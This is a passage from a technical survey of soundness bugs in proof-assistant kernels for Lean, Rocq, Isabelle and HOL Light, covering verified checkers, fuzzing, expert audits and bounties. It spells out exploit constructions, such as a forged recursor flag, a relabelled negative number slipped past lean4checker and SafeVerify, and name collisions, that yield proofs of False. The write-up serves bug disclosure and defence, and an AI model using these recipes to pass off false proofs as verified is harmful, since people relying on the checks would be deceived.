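- a new, experimental procedure for comparing universe levels
- two facts about the typing rules that the proofs need, the main one being that all types of a term are definitionally equal

Carneiro considers the code that adds declarations the most significant of these, because nobody can use a kernel without it. He has proved that Lean4Lean checks terms correctly against a fixed collection of declarations. For someone hunting bugs, inductive types and projections may matter more. The finished part of the verification would not have caught the false recursor rule that nanoda accepted, which concerned an inductive type, or the official kernel's mistake of reading a Boolean out of a proof, which concerned projections.

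Carneiro's 2019 master's thesis contains his earlier, faulty proof of the fact about types. The proof sorted derivations into numbered stages. It required that replacing a variable in a derivation from stage i with a term from stage j give a result within stage max(i, j), but in general the result is only within stage i + j. For example, two derivations from stage 3 could produce one in stage 6. Carneiro still believes the statement is true, and he has another way to reach the thesis's main result without it.

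The main result, a model of Lean in set theory, shows that Lean is consistent if the usual axioms of set theory are consistent together with any finite number of inaccessible cardinals, which are sets too large for the usual axioms to prove that they exist. The proof predates Lean 4, and Carneiro says it no longer applies directly because of nested inductive types and the eta rule for structures. In a 2025 conference abstract, he also noted that the soundness proof had yet to be formalized.

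### What a port inherits

Lean4Lean is a port of Lean's C++ kernel, so it can copy the original's errors, and Lean Kernel Arena describes it as "not really an independent implementation". Carneiro does not dispute this. His paper shows the function that infers the type of a lambda expression in both C++ and Lean, and the two versions do the same things in the same order, except that a loop becomes a recursive call. He reports that most of the bugs and peculiarities he found while working on Lean4Lean were also in the C++ kernel.

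This makes agreement between the two programs weak evidence that a proof is valid. But it helps with verification, because a proof about Lean4Lean's code also gives some evidence about the C++ code, and a failed proof may point to a bug in both, as happened with the overflow. This evidence is indirect because nobody has proved that the two programs behave alike, and a proof about Lean code cannot rule out a memory error in C++.

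One of the copied designs later proved dangerous in the official kernel. Carneiro's outline of the equality algorithm begins by looking up the two expressions in a cache of linked groups, like the one that Lean 4.33.1 had to correct. His rules let a = b and b = c give a = c when the equalities hold at the same type. The cache drops that condition, so proving the cache correct requires the unproved statement that all types of a term are equal.

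Nanoda is a better test of independence. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* describes it as an independent checker with a different approach. Nanoda parses the export file itself and builds its own expressions in Rust, so it does not use the shared field that overflowed. It can also check declarations in parallel. As the previous section described, it has its own arithmetic and does not use Lean's runtime.

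Starting afresh also meant that Bailey did not inherit the official kernel's checks. He added those on recursor rules and theorem statements only after other people's tests showed that they were missing. The Arena's figures for nanoda may overstate its correct rejections, because the Arena's set-up does not distinguish a rejection from other kinds of failure, so a crash on an invalid file could count as a correct rejection.

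People who write checkers separately may still decide doubtful cases the same way. On the Arena's 30 files without a set answer, nanoda and Lean4Lean give opposite verdicts on only two, both concerning universe levels, and nanoda runs out of time on two more. Kiota disagrees with nanoda on six and with Lean4Lean on eight. Kiota therefore seems likely to add more variety to a comparison than its modest place in the Arena implies, though these numbers are small and authors often consult the official kernel when the rules are unclear.

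### Verified checkers for Rocq, Isabelle and higher-order logic

The closest relative of Lean4Lean is MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, a formalization of Rocq's theory in Rocq together with a verified type checker. Carneiro first wrote a checker that could handle all of Mathlib and then started proving things about it, while MetaRocq's developers worked in the opposite order. MetaRocq has much stronger theorems but covers less of the language. Its checker has been proved complete as well as sound, so it has no completeness bugs in the part of Rocq it covers. Lean's checker cannot be proved complete, because Carneiro's thesis showed that no program can decide every equality that Lean's rules allow.

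As of Carneiro's 2026 paper, MetaRocq could not check Rocq's standard library. It lacked eta-conversion, the rule that a function f equals the function that takes x and returns f(x). It also lacked template polymorphism, which lets one definition of a type such as lists serve at several universe levels. For finding bugs, the guard checker is a larger omission. MetaRocq takes the guard checker's correctness as an axiom, so MetaRocq's proof would not find another soundness bug there. Lean has no guard checker, and the corresponding difficulty is in generating recursors, which Carneiro has not verified.

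MetaRocq's soundness proof also assumes that computation in Rocq's theory always terminates. Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents proving this inside Rocq, because a proof strong enough to establish Rocq's soundness would need assumptions beyond Rocq's own. Lean4Lean avoids this assumption by limiting nested calls, but as a result it sometimes stops without reaching an answer.

The project exposed a bug in Rocq related to a property called strengthening. If two expressions do not mention an assumption, deleting it should not affect whether they are equal. This needs a proof because a chain of equalities linking the two expressions may pass through others that do mention the assumption, and these stop making sense once it is deleted. Carneiro has so far been unable to prove the property for Lean and states it as a conjecture.

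Isabelle has a verified checker for a much smaller theory, its metalogic, which is the basic logic in which Isabelle defines the logics that people use. Tobias Nipkow and Simon Roßkopf formalized the metalogic in 2021 and wrote a proof checker for it. A correct checker of this kind guarantees that each step follows from the rules and axioms it was given, but not that the axioms of a logic built on top are consistent.

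In 2006, John Harrison worked on verifying his own system, HOL Light, inside HOL Light. The system is based on higher-order logic, the logic of functions and sets of functions that many proof assistants use. Candle (2022), by Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues, is a verified implementation of HOL Light built on CakeML, a verified implementation of the programming language ML. Using CakeML addresses a weakness of Lean4Lean, which depends on Lean's unverified compiler and runtime. Candle's correctness proof covers only Candle, so users of the original HOL Light benefit only if they recheck their proofs in Candle.

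## Generating and altering proofs to test a kernel

Writing or verifying a second checker takes an expert a long time. Fuzzing, which tests a program on many automatically generated or altered inputs, takes mostly computer time. It can also test a kernel on invalid proofs, which it rarely receives in everyday use.

Developers of Lean checkers have wanted such proofs for a while. In March 2025, Hill asked on the Lean forum for export files that a correct checker should reject, and for Lean programs that pass invalid declarations directly to the kernel (*Negative lean kernel tests*, 2025). Bailey had a few such tests in nanoda's test suite. The Arena now has 97 invalid proofs, but a fuzzer could also find errors that nobody has thought of.

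### Why random input fails

The simplest fuzzer sends random bytes. *Explorer structured fuzzer*, from the documentation of the experimental programming language Carbon, explains that this works badly for highly structured data because the program rejects most inputs before any interesting code runs. In a Lean export file, random bytes fail at the first character that is not JSON, and random JSON fails at the first reference to an entry that does not exist.

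A well-formed file full of random terms gets only slightly further, because the kernel stops at the first argument of the wrong type. If one random argument in ten had the right type, a term with ten applications would pass once in ten billion attempts. The kernel would hardly ever run its code for recursors, projections and inductive types, which contained many of the soundness bugs described so far.

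### Building terms from the typing rules

A generator can avoid type errors by using the typing rules in reverse. It starts with a target type and the variables in scope, and repeatedly picks a rule that produces a term of the type it needs. For the type of functions from numbers to numbers, it can introduce a variable x and then build a term of type number. It might pick the successor function, which takes another number, and then pick x. The result is the function that maps x to its successor. A size limit ensures that the generator finishes.

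Generating well-typed terms is harder in Lean or Rocq than in most programming languages, because proofs are terms, and finding a term of an arbitrary type can mean proving an arbitrary theorem. If the type is n + m = m + n, the generator has to find a proof by induction. It can avoid this by building a term first and then working out its type. But types in these systems can contain terms, so the generator also has to decide whether terms are definitionally equal. If it uses the kernel's procedure for this, any bugs in that procedure will also affect the generator.

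A correctly built term is valid, so a checker that rejects it probably has a completeness bug. To look for soundness bugs, the generator must break a rule on purpose, for instance by claiming that a finished term has a type it does not have. XDsmith, a fuzzer for the programming language Dafny, works in a similar way to test Dafny's verifier, which checks that programs meet their specifications. *Randomised Testing of the Compiler for a Verification-Aware Programming Language* (Donaldson, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) explains that XDsmith generates each specification so that the correct outcome is known in advance. Any other outcome points to a bug in the verifier.

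Universe levels suit this approach well because a tester can check the answers with simple arithmetic. A level expression consists of zero, variables, "plus one", max, and an operation called imax. The value of imax(u, v) is 0 if v is 0, and max(u, v) otherwise. A generator can produce two random expressions, call the kernel's function for deciding whether the first is always at most the second, and try a few small numbers for the variables. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "always-decline"*, a page that also describes the tests, documents a bug that this would catch. Nanoda accepted

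imax(u, v) + 1 ≤ imax(u, v)

although setting both variables to 0 turns it into 1 ≤ 0. A proof could use this to move a type down to a lower universe level and derive False. Bailey has since fixed the bug.

### Changing one field of a valid file

An altering fuzzer starts from a file that checkers accept and changes one thing. It might flip a flag, add one to a count, delete an entry, or point a reference at a different expression. The rest of the file is still valid, so the checker parses the file and reaches the altered part. Lean Kernel Arena offers a suitable starting collection of 140 valid and 97 invalid files. The collection totals 8.4 MB and excludes tests larger than 10 MB.

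Small alterations can have serious effects. The invalid test `constlevels` gives a constant the wrong number of universe levels. The official kernel relied on always being able to unfold a definition at a certain point. With the wrong number of levels, the unfolding failed and the kernel corrupted its memory. A fuzzer that adds or removes levels could well have found this bug, and a crash would have revealed it without a second checker.

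Another test, `proj-of-prop`, has one argument of the wrong type. It defines a structure, `Wrapper`, whose only field is a proof of False, and builds a `Wrapper` from a proof of True. Reading the field then appears to give a proof of False. A checker accepts this if it works out the type of the structure without checking the argument inside.

Some checkers in the Arena still accept files with errors of this kind. The table gives results from the copy of 28 November 2026. The last three descriptions are inferred from the test names.

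| Test | Error in the file | Entries that accept it, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| `constlevels` | wrong number of universe levels for a constant | none |
| `proj-of-prop` | argument of the wrong type | none |
| `nat-rec-rules` | false rule in the recursor for the natural numbers | none |
| `const-level-arity` | wrong number of universe levels | canonical-min, rpylean |
| `inductive-forged-all` | forged list of the types defined together | rpylean |
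| `nested-rec-rule-nfields` | wrong number of fields in a rule for a nested type | metalean-slow, metalean-fast, nanoclo-fortran |

### A forged flag on the natural numbers

A recursor normally computes only when its argument's constructor is known. For example, the kernel cannot simplify "double n" while n is unknown.

Lean makes an exception for certain propositions, including equality. The only way to build a proof of a = a is reflexivity, which stores no data, so the kernel may treat an unknown proof of a = a as reflexivity and continue computing. Lean calls a recursor K-like if it allows this, and the export file records this in a field named `k`.

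Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-k-lie"* describes a file of 106 lines that claims the recursor for the natural numbers is K-like. A checker that trusts the claim replaces any unknown number with zero. The file uses a property g that is True at zero and False at every successor. The checker then computes:

g(n) = g(0) = True, for an unknown n (by the forged permission)

g(1) = False (by the ordinary rule for successors)

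By the first line, the trivial proof of True also proves "for every n, g(n)". Applying that theorem to 1 gives a proof of g(1). Numbers written out in full, such as 1, bypass the K-like shortcut, so the checker uses the ordinary rule and finds that g(1) is False. The proof of g(1) it accepted is therefore a proof of False.

The same permission would make different numbers equal. Let h(0) = 0 and h(m + 1) = m + 1, so that h returns its argument. The checker would accept h(n) = 0 for every n and also compute h(1) = 1, which together give 0 = 1.

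A checker can prevent this by working out the field from the type's definition, as Kiota does. A K-like recursor needs a type that is a proposition and has exactly one constructor, which stores no data. The natural numbers are not a proposition and have two constructors, so the correct value is false. The checker can either reject the file because the two values differ or ignore the file's value. If it ignores the value, it cannot simplify g(n) for an unknown n, and the proof fails. All 36 entries in the Arena reject `nat-rec-k-lie`. A related test, `rec-k-lie`, appears from its name to use the same forgery on another type. For that test, 35 entries reject the file and one declines it.

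A fuzzer could find this flaw without constructing g. It would only have to change `k` from false to true in a valid file, then compare a checker that uses the field without checking it with one that rejects the mismatch. But a checker that ignores the field would also accept the altered file, harmlessly, so the disagreement only suggests a flaw. Somebody would still have to build a proof of False to confirm it.

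### Changes that must not alter the verdict

Metamorphic testing changes an input in a way that should not affect the result. It needs only one checker, because the tester compares that checker's verdicts before and after the change. In an export file, the tester could rename variables consistently, add an unused definition, or swap two declarations that don't depend on each other.

Two Arena tests change the numbering of the entries in an export file. The program lean4export numbers them in order without gaps, but the format requires only that the numbers be integers. The test `sparse-name-index` leaves gaps, and `level-index-out-of-order` lists levels in an unusual order. Both files are valid, and they have four and six lines respectively. Of the 36 checkers in the Arena, 31 accept both files and five, including nanoda, decline both. A checker that stored entries under the wrong numbers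 could change what a theorem states, so unusual numbering is worth testing even though lean4export never produces it.

Some changes that look harmless alter the verdict. One would expect a term to remain acceptable after a step of computation. The names of two Arena files, `subject-reduction-redex` and `subject-reduction-reduct`, suggest a term before and after such a step. The official kernel and 23 other entries accept the first and reject the second. The Arena sets no expected answer for either. Renumbering is safe, but a tester who replaced terms with equal ones would get many false alarms because of the gaps in the equality procedure described earlier.

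### An altering fuzzer with two checkers

The following procedure combines alteration with differential testing. A and B are two checkers, as independent as possible.

```
pool = small export files that A and B both accept
repeat:
    file = a random member of pool
    alt  = file with one field changed
    run A and B on alt, each with a time and memory limit
    if one accepts and the other rejects:
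        save reduce(alt)
    else if alt reached code that no earlier file reached:
        add alt to pool

reduce(f):
    repeat:
        delete a declaration or simplify a term in f
        undo the change unless A and B still disagree as before
    until no change survives
    return f
```

A fuzzer must distinguish a kernel rejecting a file from a kernel failing to check it. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "evmlean"* describes a kernel for the Ethereum virtual machine that declines a file, rather than rejecting it, when it runs out of resources. The Arena's set-up for nanoda does not separate crashes from rejections, so a fuzzer would need to read nanoda's output directly. Otherwise it would save a supposed soundness bug in kernel A each time nanoda crashed on a valid file.

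Reducing a failing case makes it easier to read. The reducer must check that the disagreement still concerns the same declaration and rule, since a deletion can remove the original fault and introduce another. People also reduce failing cases by hand. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that exploited a kernel bug, and Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of False before reporting it to Lean's developers.

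The fuzzer decides which files to add to the pool using code coverage, a record of which parts of a program have run. If a change makes the kernel reach a new branch, the fuzzer keeps the file and alters it again. It can then satisfy several conditions one at a time, whereas blind alteration would have to satisfy them all at once. But coverage is a poor guide to missing checks, because a missing check has no code to reach. Full coverage would not have revealed Nanoda's mistake of comparing the file's recursor rules with themselves, because the faulty code could run on any valid file with an inductive type.

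The tester also has to sort disagreements between checkers. If the fuzzer alters the definition of `Nat.add`, one checker may detect that the definition no longer matches its built-in arithmetic, while another does not compare the two. *Future work and open issues*, a chapter of *Type Checking in Lean 4*, states that the Lean community has no settled way to make this comparison without trusting the exporter. Unless the tester filters out this known gap, the fuzzer could report it thousands of times.

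Starting files must be quick to check because the kernel checks them again after every alteration, and Mathlib takes far too long. On the 6.3 KB `nat-rec-k-lie` file, the official kernel takes 28 milliseconds, which allows about 2.4 million runs on one processor core in 19 hours. A program that only parses the file takes 27 milliseconds, so start-up and parsing probably account for most of the official kernel's time. A fuzzer that kept the kernel running and sent it declarations directly might be much faster.

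### What fuzzing found in Dafny's compiler

Donaldson and colleagues provide detailed measurements from a related problem, finding bugs in the Dafny compiler. Such a bug can make a program misbehave even though the verifier has correctly approved it. Donaldson and colleagues wrote two fuzzers, fuzz-d and DafnyFuzz, and switched the verifier off during testing to save time. Their results therefore concern the compiler and don't directly show how well fuzzing finds errors in a proof checker.

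Both fuzzers build programs from the top down, choosing at random among the language features allowed at each point. Fuzz-d may generate unsafe operations, which it repairs in a second pass by adding protective wrappers. DafnyFuzz runs each statement as it generates it and changes any that would, for example, divide by zero.

Dafny can compile a program into several languages. At the time of testing, the fuzzers compared the C#, Go, Python, Java and JavaScript versions. A mistake in code that all five versions share could make them agree on a wrong answer, so Donaldson and colleagues added other test oracles. Fuzz-d contains its own interpreter, and DafnyFuzz predicts the value of every variable. DafnyFuzz also rewrites programs into equivalent ones, for instance by turning a + b into b + a. This metamorphic test identified one bug. For fuzz-d, comparing the five versions was the most effective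 oracle.

The two fuzzers found 24 previously unknown bugs, of which Dafny's developers had confirmed 18 and fixed nine. Donaldson and colleagues classify nine as soundness issues, meaning that the compiler produced code that ran but behaved differently from the source program. Dafny's developers had labelled five of these as soundness issues, and the researchers classified the other four themselves. In one case, the Java version of a program reported that a set containing a single array had two elements. The remaining bugs mostly crashed the compiler or produced code that the next compiler rejected, and these are closer to completeness bugs in a kernel.

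Some easily triggered bugs made others harder to find. One crash cut the rate at which DafnyFuzz could successfully compile programs to 3% of what it had been. The researchers had to stop generating programs with the affected features until the developers fixed such bugs. In the meantime, they could not test those features in combination with others, although such combinations caused some of the bugs they found. A kernel fuzzer would have the same difficulty with known disagreements.

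The researchers also measured coverage in three eight-hour runs per fuzzer. On average, XDsmith reached 33% of the lines in Dafny's code, DafnyFuzz 39% and fuzz-d 46%. The developers' own tests reached 74%, partly because they also covered verification features that the new fuzzers did not target. Despite their lower coverage, the fuzzers found bugs that those tests had missed. But a run that found no bugs would have been little evidence about the code it never reached, which on average was more than half of the total.

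A further experiment measured how many small faults, deliberately added to the compiler, each set of tests detected. All three fuzzers detected faults that the developers' tests missed. The same method would suit a kernel. A tester could delete one check at a time and see whether the fuzzer detects the change. This would be a better guide than coverage to how much confidence a run that finds no bugs justifies.

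### A fuzzing run on a verified Lean program

Gopinathan's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, posted on kirancodes.me in April 2026, describes a larger run on lean-zip, a Lean program that compresses and decompresses files. The program comes with a proof that decompression restores the original data for inputs below one gigabyte. Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude, the AI agent doing the testing, would not know that the code was verified. Claude then set up AFL++, a fuzzer that uses code coverage to choose inputs, and tools that detect memory errors.

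Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and tried 105.8 million inputs, starting from 359 files. They found four inputs that caused crashes, which Gopinathan traced to two bugs. One was in lean-zip's archive reader, which the proofs did not cover. The reader used a size written in the file without checking it, and could run out of memory. The fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code.

The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes of memory, where the extra 24 hold information about the array. The calculation uses 64-bit numbers, so it wraps around at 2⁶⁴. If a program asks for the largest possible n,

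24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps to 23

and the runtime reserves only 23 bytes. The program then reads data into this space as if it were enormous and can overwrite whatever comes after it. A ZIP file of 156 bytes was enough to trigger the bug, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point.

This was not a kernel soundness bug, and Gopinathan did not use it to prove anything false. But memory errors in the runtime can become soundness bugs, as the counter overflow fixed in Lean 4.33.1 did. Gopinathan compares the result with an earlier study of C compilers, in which the fuzzer Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisation passes but some in its unverified front end.

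### Bugs that generated inputs are unlikely to reach

Random generation works best when one wrong value is enough to cause a visible failure, but many kernel bugs need several unusual features together. If a bug needs three features, and each appears independently in one generated declaration in a hundred, only one declaration in a million contains all three, and they still have to be connected in the right way. According to Leonardo de Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the bug behind the false Collatz disproof needed two unusual things together: a nested inductive type with a parameter that the type did not really use, and a declaration sent straight to the kernel. A generator that only imitated ordinary Lean code would be unlikely to produce this combination.

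Bugs that only very large inputs trigger are another obstacle. Carneiro's overflow needed millions of nested operations, and a later bug needed a structure with 2³² fields. A fuzzer that prioritizes small files that are quick to check will never produce either unless its designer thinks to add a rule for repeating an operation many times. Errors in arithmetic on very large numbers may depend on particular digits as well as on size.

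The order of checks can matter too, since the cache of linked equalities failed only after a particular sequence of them. Changing one field rarely creates such a sequence, and code coverage does little to help find one, because each step runs code that ordinary proofs already use. To find it, a person or program has to work out from the source code which conditions the cache relies on, then design a proof that violates them.

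## Expert audits, bounties and the places where kernels fail

An expert auditor works from the kernel's source code. The code relies on invariants, conditions that its programmers expect always to hold, such as "this number is never negative". The auditor lists these invariants, looks for one that the code assumes without checking, and builds a declaration that breaks it. The auditor then uses the broken invariant to prove False, which shows that the flaw matters. Carneiro (2016) observed in *Talk on Formal Verification* that people usually show a bug in a prover is real by proving a contradiction.

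### From a broken assumption to a proof of False

The developers of Coq, now Rocq, keep a public file of critical bugs, and one entry from version 8.5 is simple enough to show every step. Coq's native evaluator speeds up computation by translating definitions into the programming language OCaml and compiling them. In the translation, the name `α` became `__U03b1_`, after the letter's number in the Unicode standard. The evaluator relied on different Coq names getting different OCaml names, but nothing stopped a user from also choosing the name `__U03b1_`. An attacker could define two propositions and reason as follows:

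α := True

__U03b1_ := False

α = __U03b1_ (by the native evaluator, which has one name for both)

True = False (by unfolding the two definitions)

The trivial proof of True is then also a proof of False. Coq's developers fixed the translation in May 2016. The bug affecting types with more than 255 constructors has the same form. The virtual machine confused two constructors of such a type, so a property that is True for one and False for the other proves False.

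In January 2012 Matthias Schmalz asked on the Isabelle mailing list whether any prover gave stronger guarantees than Isabelle. Mark Adams, author of the small prover HOL Zero, replied with a checklist of risks for systems like Isabelle and HOL Light, in which only the kernel's functions can create a theorem. He put substitution first among the risks in the kernel itself, and thought that most or perhaps all provers based on higher-order logic had got it wrong at some stage. For example, the statement "there is a y different from x" is true for every number x, but replacing x with y without first renaming the existing y gives "there is a y different from y", which is false.

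Rocq's kernel numbers its variables instead of naming them, and it has to adjust the numbers whenever it moves a term. At least five of the bugs listed in the critical-bugs file are mistakes in this renumbering or in substitution, and two of them were in the guard checker.

The rest of Adams's checklist concerns the software around the kernel. A routine may load theorems from disk without their proofs, or the programming language may let a user overwrite the kernel's data. The display may also mislead readers about what the kernel proved.

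### What Rocq's record contains

The edition of the file that came with Coq 8.20 lists 49 fixed bugs, six unfixed ones and one that was probably never exploitable. It predates the Rocq bugs reported in 2026. Grouping the fixed bugs by component gives these counts:

| Component | Fixed bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled evaluators only | 16 | two constructors of a large type confused |
| Universe levels | 8 | a level two steps up simplified to one step up |
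| Modules | 6 | universe constraints missing from compiled files |
| Guard checker | 5 | wrong variable numbers in nested definitions |
| Ordinary evaluator, alone or with the compiled ones | 4 | arrays compared after a change that should have been undone |
| Axioms and specifications in the library | 4 | wrong specification of a floating-point comparison |
| Everything else | 6 | missing substitution in a pattern match |

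Four of the module bugs also involve universe levels. The compiled evaluators (the virtual machine and the native evaluator) account for a third of the list, and coqchk contains neither. Coq's developers mark 23 of the 49 bugs as not affecting coqchk, including all 16 in the first row, so rechecking a library with it is more useful than the code it shares with Coq would suggest. They mark the five guard checker bugs with a question mark.

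Only seven entries record how somebody found the bug. Enrico Tassi found one by running coqchk on the Mathematical Components library. In five cases, a developer investigating another bug report or an unexpected failure worked out that the cause could be exploited. The seventh looks most like a deliberate search. Gaëtan Gilbert forced several types to share a universe level, which exposed constraints that Coq had failed to record. Four other people then found variants of the attack, some of which worked in older versions.

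The other 42 entries give only the finders' names, so the file does not show what share of the bugs came from deliberate search. Of the 49 entries, 31 credit at least one of four Coq developers: Gilbert, Maxime Dénès, Pierre-Marie Pédrot and Guillaume Melquiond, so knowledge of the code seems to have mattered more in finding bugs than the number of proofs users ran through it.

Bugs also cluster. Gilbert's bug, two others about universe levels and one about recursors go back to a single change made on 23 May 2006, which let one definition of a type be used at several universe levels. Coq's developers fixed the first of the universe bugs in 2011, and the more general forms in August and November 2019. An auditor who has read about a fix therefore has good reason to look for other ways to break the same assumption.

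### The guard checker and an axiom about propositions

One older entry is a contradiction between an axiom and Coq's guard checker, not a programming slip. The axiom, used in Coq's library of sets, was propositional extensionality, which makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. Schepler, Dénès and Azevedo de Amorim discovered the contradiction.

The conflict needs only one small definition. Let T be a proposition with a single constructor c, which takes a function from False to T and returns a proof of T. False has no proofs, so a function from False to anything is easy to write. Both T and "False implies T" are therefore provable. Each implies the other, and the axiom makes them equal:

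(False → T) = T

Next, define a recursive function `loop` that takes a proof of T and returns a proof of False. Its argument must have the form c(f), where f is a function from False to T. By the equation above, f can be converted into a proof of T. Call the converted version f′, and define

loop(c(f)) = loop(f′)

The guard checker accepts a recursive call if the new argument is a part of the old one. It counted f as a part of c(f), which is correct. It also counted f′ as a part of c(f), on the assumption that converting a term along an equality changes only its type. So it accepted the definition, and applying `loop` to any proof of T gives a proof of False.

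Bruno Barras and Dénès made Coq's guard checker stricter in October 2014 because its rule conflicted with propositional extensionality. Coq's developers describe the conflict as "not a bug per se but an incompatibility discovered late". The library of sets had been inconsistent since version 6.1. Differential testing against a program with the same rule could not have revealed the conflict. Finding it required checking whether the rule was compatible with the axioms that people used. Lean includes propositional extensionality among its three official axioms, but it has no guard checker that could conflict with it.

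### One critical bug a year

Coq's developers have fixed critical bugs much less evenly than the often quoted rate of one critical bug a year suggests. Of the bugs listed in the critical-bugs file, they fixed six between October 2004 and the end of 2013, which is less than one a year. They fixed the other 43 between January 2014 and the release of version 8.20 in 2024, or about four a year. The quoted rate comes from a paper by Sozeau and colleagues, and Monniaux and Boulmé repeat it.

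This does not mean that the kernel became worse. Coq gained features in those years, including the native evaluator and built-in arrays, and new features bring new bugs. Melquiond found three memory errors in floating-point and array operations that version 8.13 had introduced. More people may also have been looking, and the developers kept better records. The edition that came with Coq 8.16.1 still carried the heading "Preliminary compilation" and named three bugs yet to be added, all already fixed in version 8.8.1.

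The total of 49 bugs also depends on what counts. One never reached a release, and another was Coq's failure to report that a user had switched off a safety check. Four were conflicts or mistakes in the library's axioms and specifications, which a strict count of kernel bugs would leave out.

Most importantly, the rate measures discoveries, and a bug can exist for years before anyone finds it. The 2006 change left exploitable flaws in Coq for 13 years. A year with few discoveries may mean that few bugs remain or that nobody looked in the right place.

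The number of bugs is also a poor measure of the danger to an ordinary user. Georges Gonthier found a flaw in the ordinary evaluator that Coq's developers considered "unrealistic to be exploited by chance". But they rated an error in long multiplication as critical because it made every calculation with Coq's big-number library wrong on 32-bit machines.

### A negative natural number in Lean

Lean's kernel relies on a similar assumption about numbers, which Hanson (2026) showed how to break in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* on 4 January 2026. When a term contains a natural number literal, the kernel assumes the object stored in memory is a natural number. Ordinary Lean code cannot violate this assumption, but code marked `unsafe` can relabel an object of one type as another. Hanson relabelled the integer −4,294,967,296 as a natural number, then used a metaprogram to put it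 into a definition called `badNat` and send that definition directly to the kernel.

The kernel's fast arithmetic could not handle the result. Writing M for 9,223,372,036,854,775,807, which is 2⁶³ − 1, the kernel accepted both of these claims:

badNat ≤ M is false

M < badNat is false

For natural numbers, one of the two comparisons must be true. Hanson used the contradiction to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and the proof's list of axioms showed only propositional extensionality.

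Two checking tools, lean4checker and SafeVerify, accepted the proof. lean4checker sends the declarations in a compiled Lean file through the kernel a second time. SafeVerify does the same and also compares the submission with a reference file that states the theorem. Both load compiled files, which preserve the malformed object exactly. Comparator did not accept the proof, because lean4export wrote the number out as 4,294,967,296. That is less than M, so the first claim fails and the kernel rejects the proof.

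SafeVerify also had its own fault. Its developer, who posts as GasStationManager, had always meant to ban unsafe definitions, but SafeVerify checked for them after replaying the declarations through the kernel. The replay skips unsafe definitions, so the check found none. GasStationManager moved the check before the replay less than six hours after Hanson's post. The acceptance by lean4checker did not depend on such a mistake, because lean4checker gave the same kernel the same object.

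People disagreed about whether the kernel was at fault. GasStationManager thought that a kernel with its own arithmetic should either make that arithmetic robust or leave it to the compiler. Böving replied that the numbers were not the real issue. In his view, the kernel may assume that all its data come from the constructors of safe Lean code, and it cannot check every memory address it follows. As another example of such an assumption, he pointed out that the kernel compares expressions using their stored hash codes, which are numbers computed from each expression's contents. He was almost willing to bet that somebody could build an expression with a false hash code and get strange results.

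The Lean Language Reference took a similar position in July on the bug that Lean 4.32.1 fixed. This is reasonable as long as people check untrusted proofs by exporting them, since the negative number does not survive export. It also means SafeVerify's fix closed only one route of attack. A tool that loads an attacker's compiled files still depends on assumptions that the attacker can break.

Hanson says he worked out the example partly by thinking about easier ones with `native_decide`, the command that trusts compiled code inside a proof. The simplest is a Boolean he called `tralse`, which is defined as true but has an attached instruction telling the compiler to use false. It can therefore be proved true by computing with the definition and false by running the compiled code. GasStationManager remarked that the bad number would not have made `native_decide` go wrong, and 14 minutes later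 Hanson posted a version that did. In that version, the compiled code evaluated `badNat` as both greater than 2⁶³ − 1 and less than 2⁶³. However, the list of axioms also included two extra ones that indicate reliance on the compiler.

Böving suspected that Rocq's kernel was open to the same kind of attack, and the critical-bugs file supports this. Until version 8.19, coqchk did not properly check the data in the compiled files it read. Carneiro found that a specially made file could crash it or make it run arbitrary code. One of the six unfixed bugs is also of this kind. If an unsafe proof command produces a badly typed term, evaluating that term can corrupt the memory of the compiled evaluators.

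### Paying people to look

A bounty is one way to get outsiders to do this work. *HOL Zero*, the read-me file of Adams's prover, offers $100 for any soundness-related problem, with rules in a separate file. In the thread that Schmalz started, Adams wrote that he rewarded anyone who found a new vulnerability and that his website listed all those found, including his own. His checklist included misleading displays, so the offer appears to go well beyond kernel bugs.

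Neither the read-me file nor Adams's emails state how many rewards he paid. Even if nobody had claimed one, that would be weak evidence for HOL Zero's soundness, since $100 buys little of an expert's time and the system deliberately lacks the automation most users want. The public list of vulnerabilities may be more valuable than the rewards. Adams urged other developers to publish theirs too, and a record like Rocq's lets auditors learn from old mistakes.

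Rewards for ordinary theorems can give someone who finds a bug a reason to keep it secret, because they can use it to cheat. TheoremMarketplace, a website that offers bounties for Lean proofs, relied on a checker to decide who had earned a bounty. Hanson pointed out that his construction could in principle have been used to claim those bounties. Vadim Fomin, who runs the site, replied that it paid only in play money because he had not been confident that it was robust. In November 2024, when a user of the Lean forum was offering rewards for simple theorems, another member suggested a bounty on False instead, so that people would start pointing out the vulnerabilities.

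Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, doubted that the problem deserved so much attention. He wrote in the 2012 thread that he had never seen a piece of work spoilt by a soundness bug in a prover, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. Adams answered that companies would one day outsource proofs to contractors, and that commercial pressure would tempt some of them to exploit such bugs. Paulson's experience was with people who wanted their theorems to be true, so it is weak evidence of how such contractors would behave.

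### Whether a simpler logic means fewer bugs

Defenders of HOL Light and similar systems argue that a simple logic needs only a small kernel, and that a small kernel has fewer bugs. Adams counted about 500 lines in HOL Light's kernel in 2012, compared with a few thousand in most systems of the same family. Rocq's record gives this argument some support, because 13 of the 49 fixed bugs could not have occurred in HOL Light, where higher-order logic has neither a guard checker nor universe levels.

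A small kernel is also easier to verify. *HOL with Definitions* (Kumar, Arthan and colleagues) gives a machine-checked proof that HOL Light's kernel is sound, including its rules for accepting new definitions. Lean4Lean still lacks a proof for the corresponding code.

But many kernel bugs have little to do with the logic. Rocq's compiled evaluators, which had 16 bugs, were added for speed, and a system with a simpler logic would take the same risk if it added such evaluators. Isabelle's kernel runs proofs in parallel, so one proof can cite another that is unfinished. According to a second-hand anecdote, the first parallel version let a proof cite itself, which was enough to prove False.

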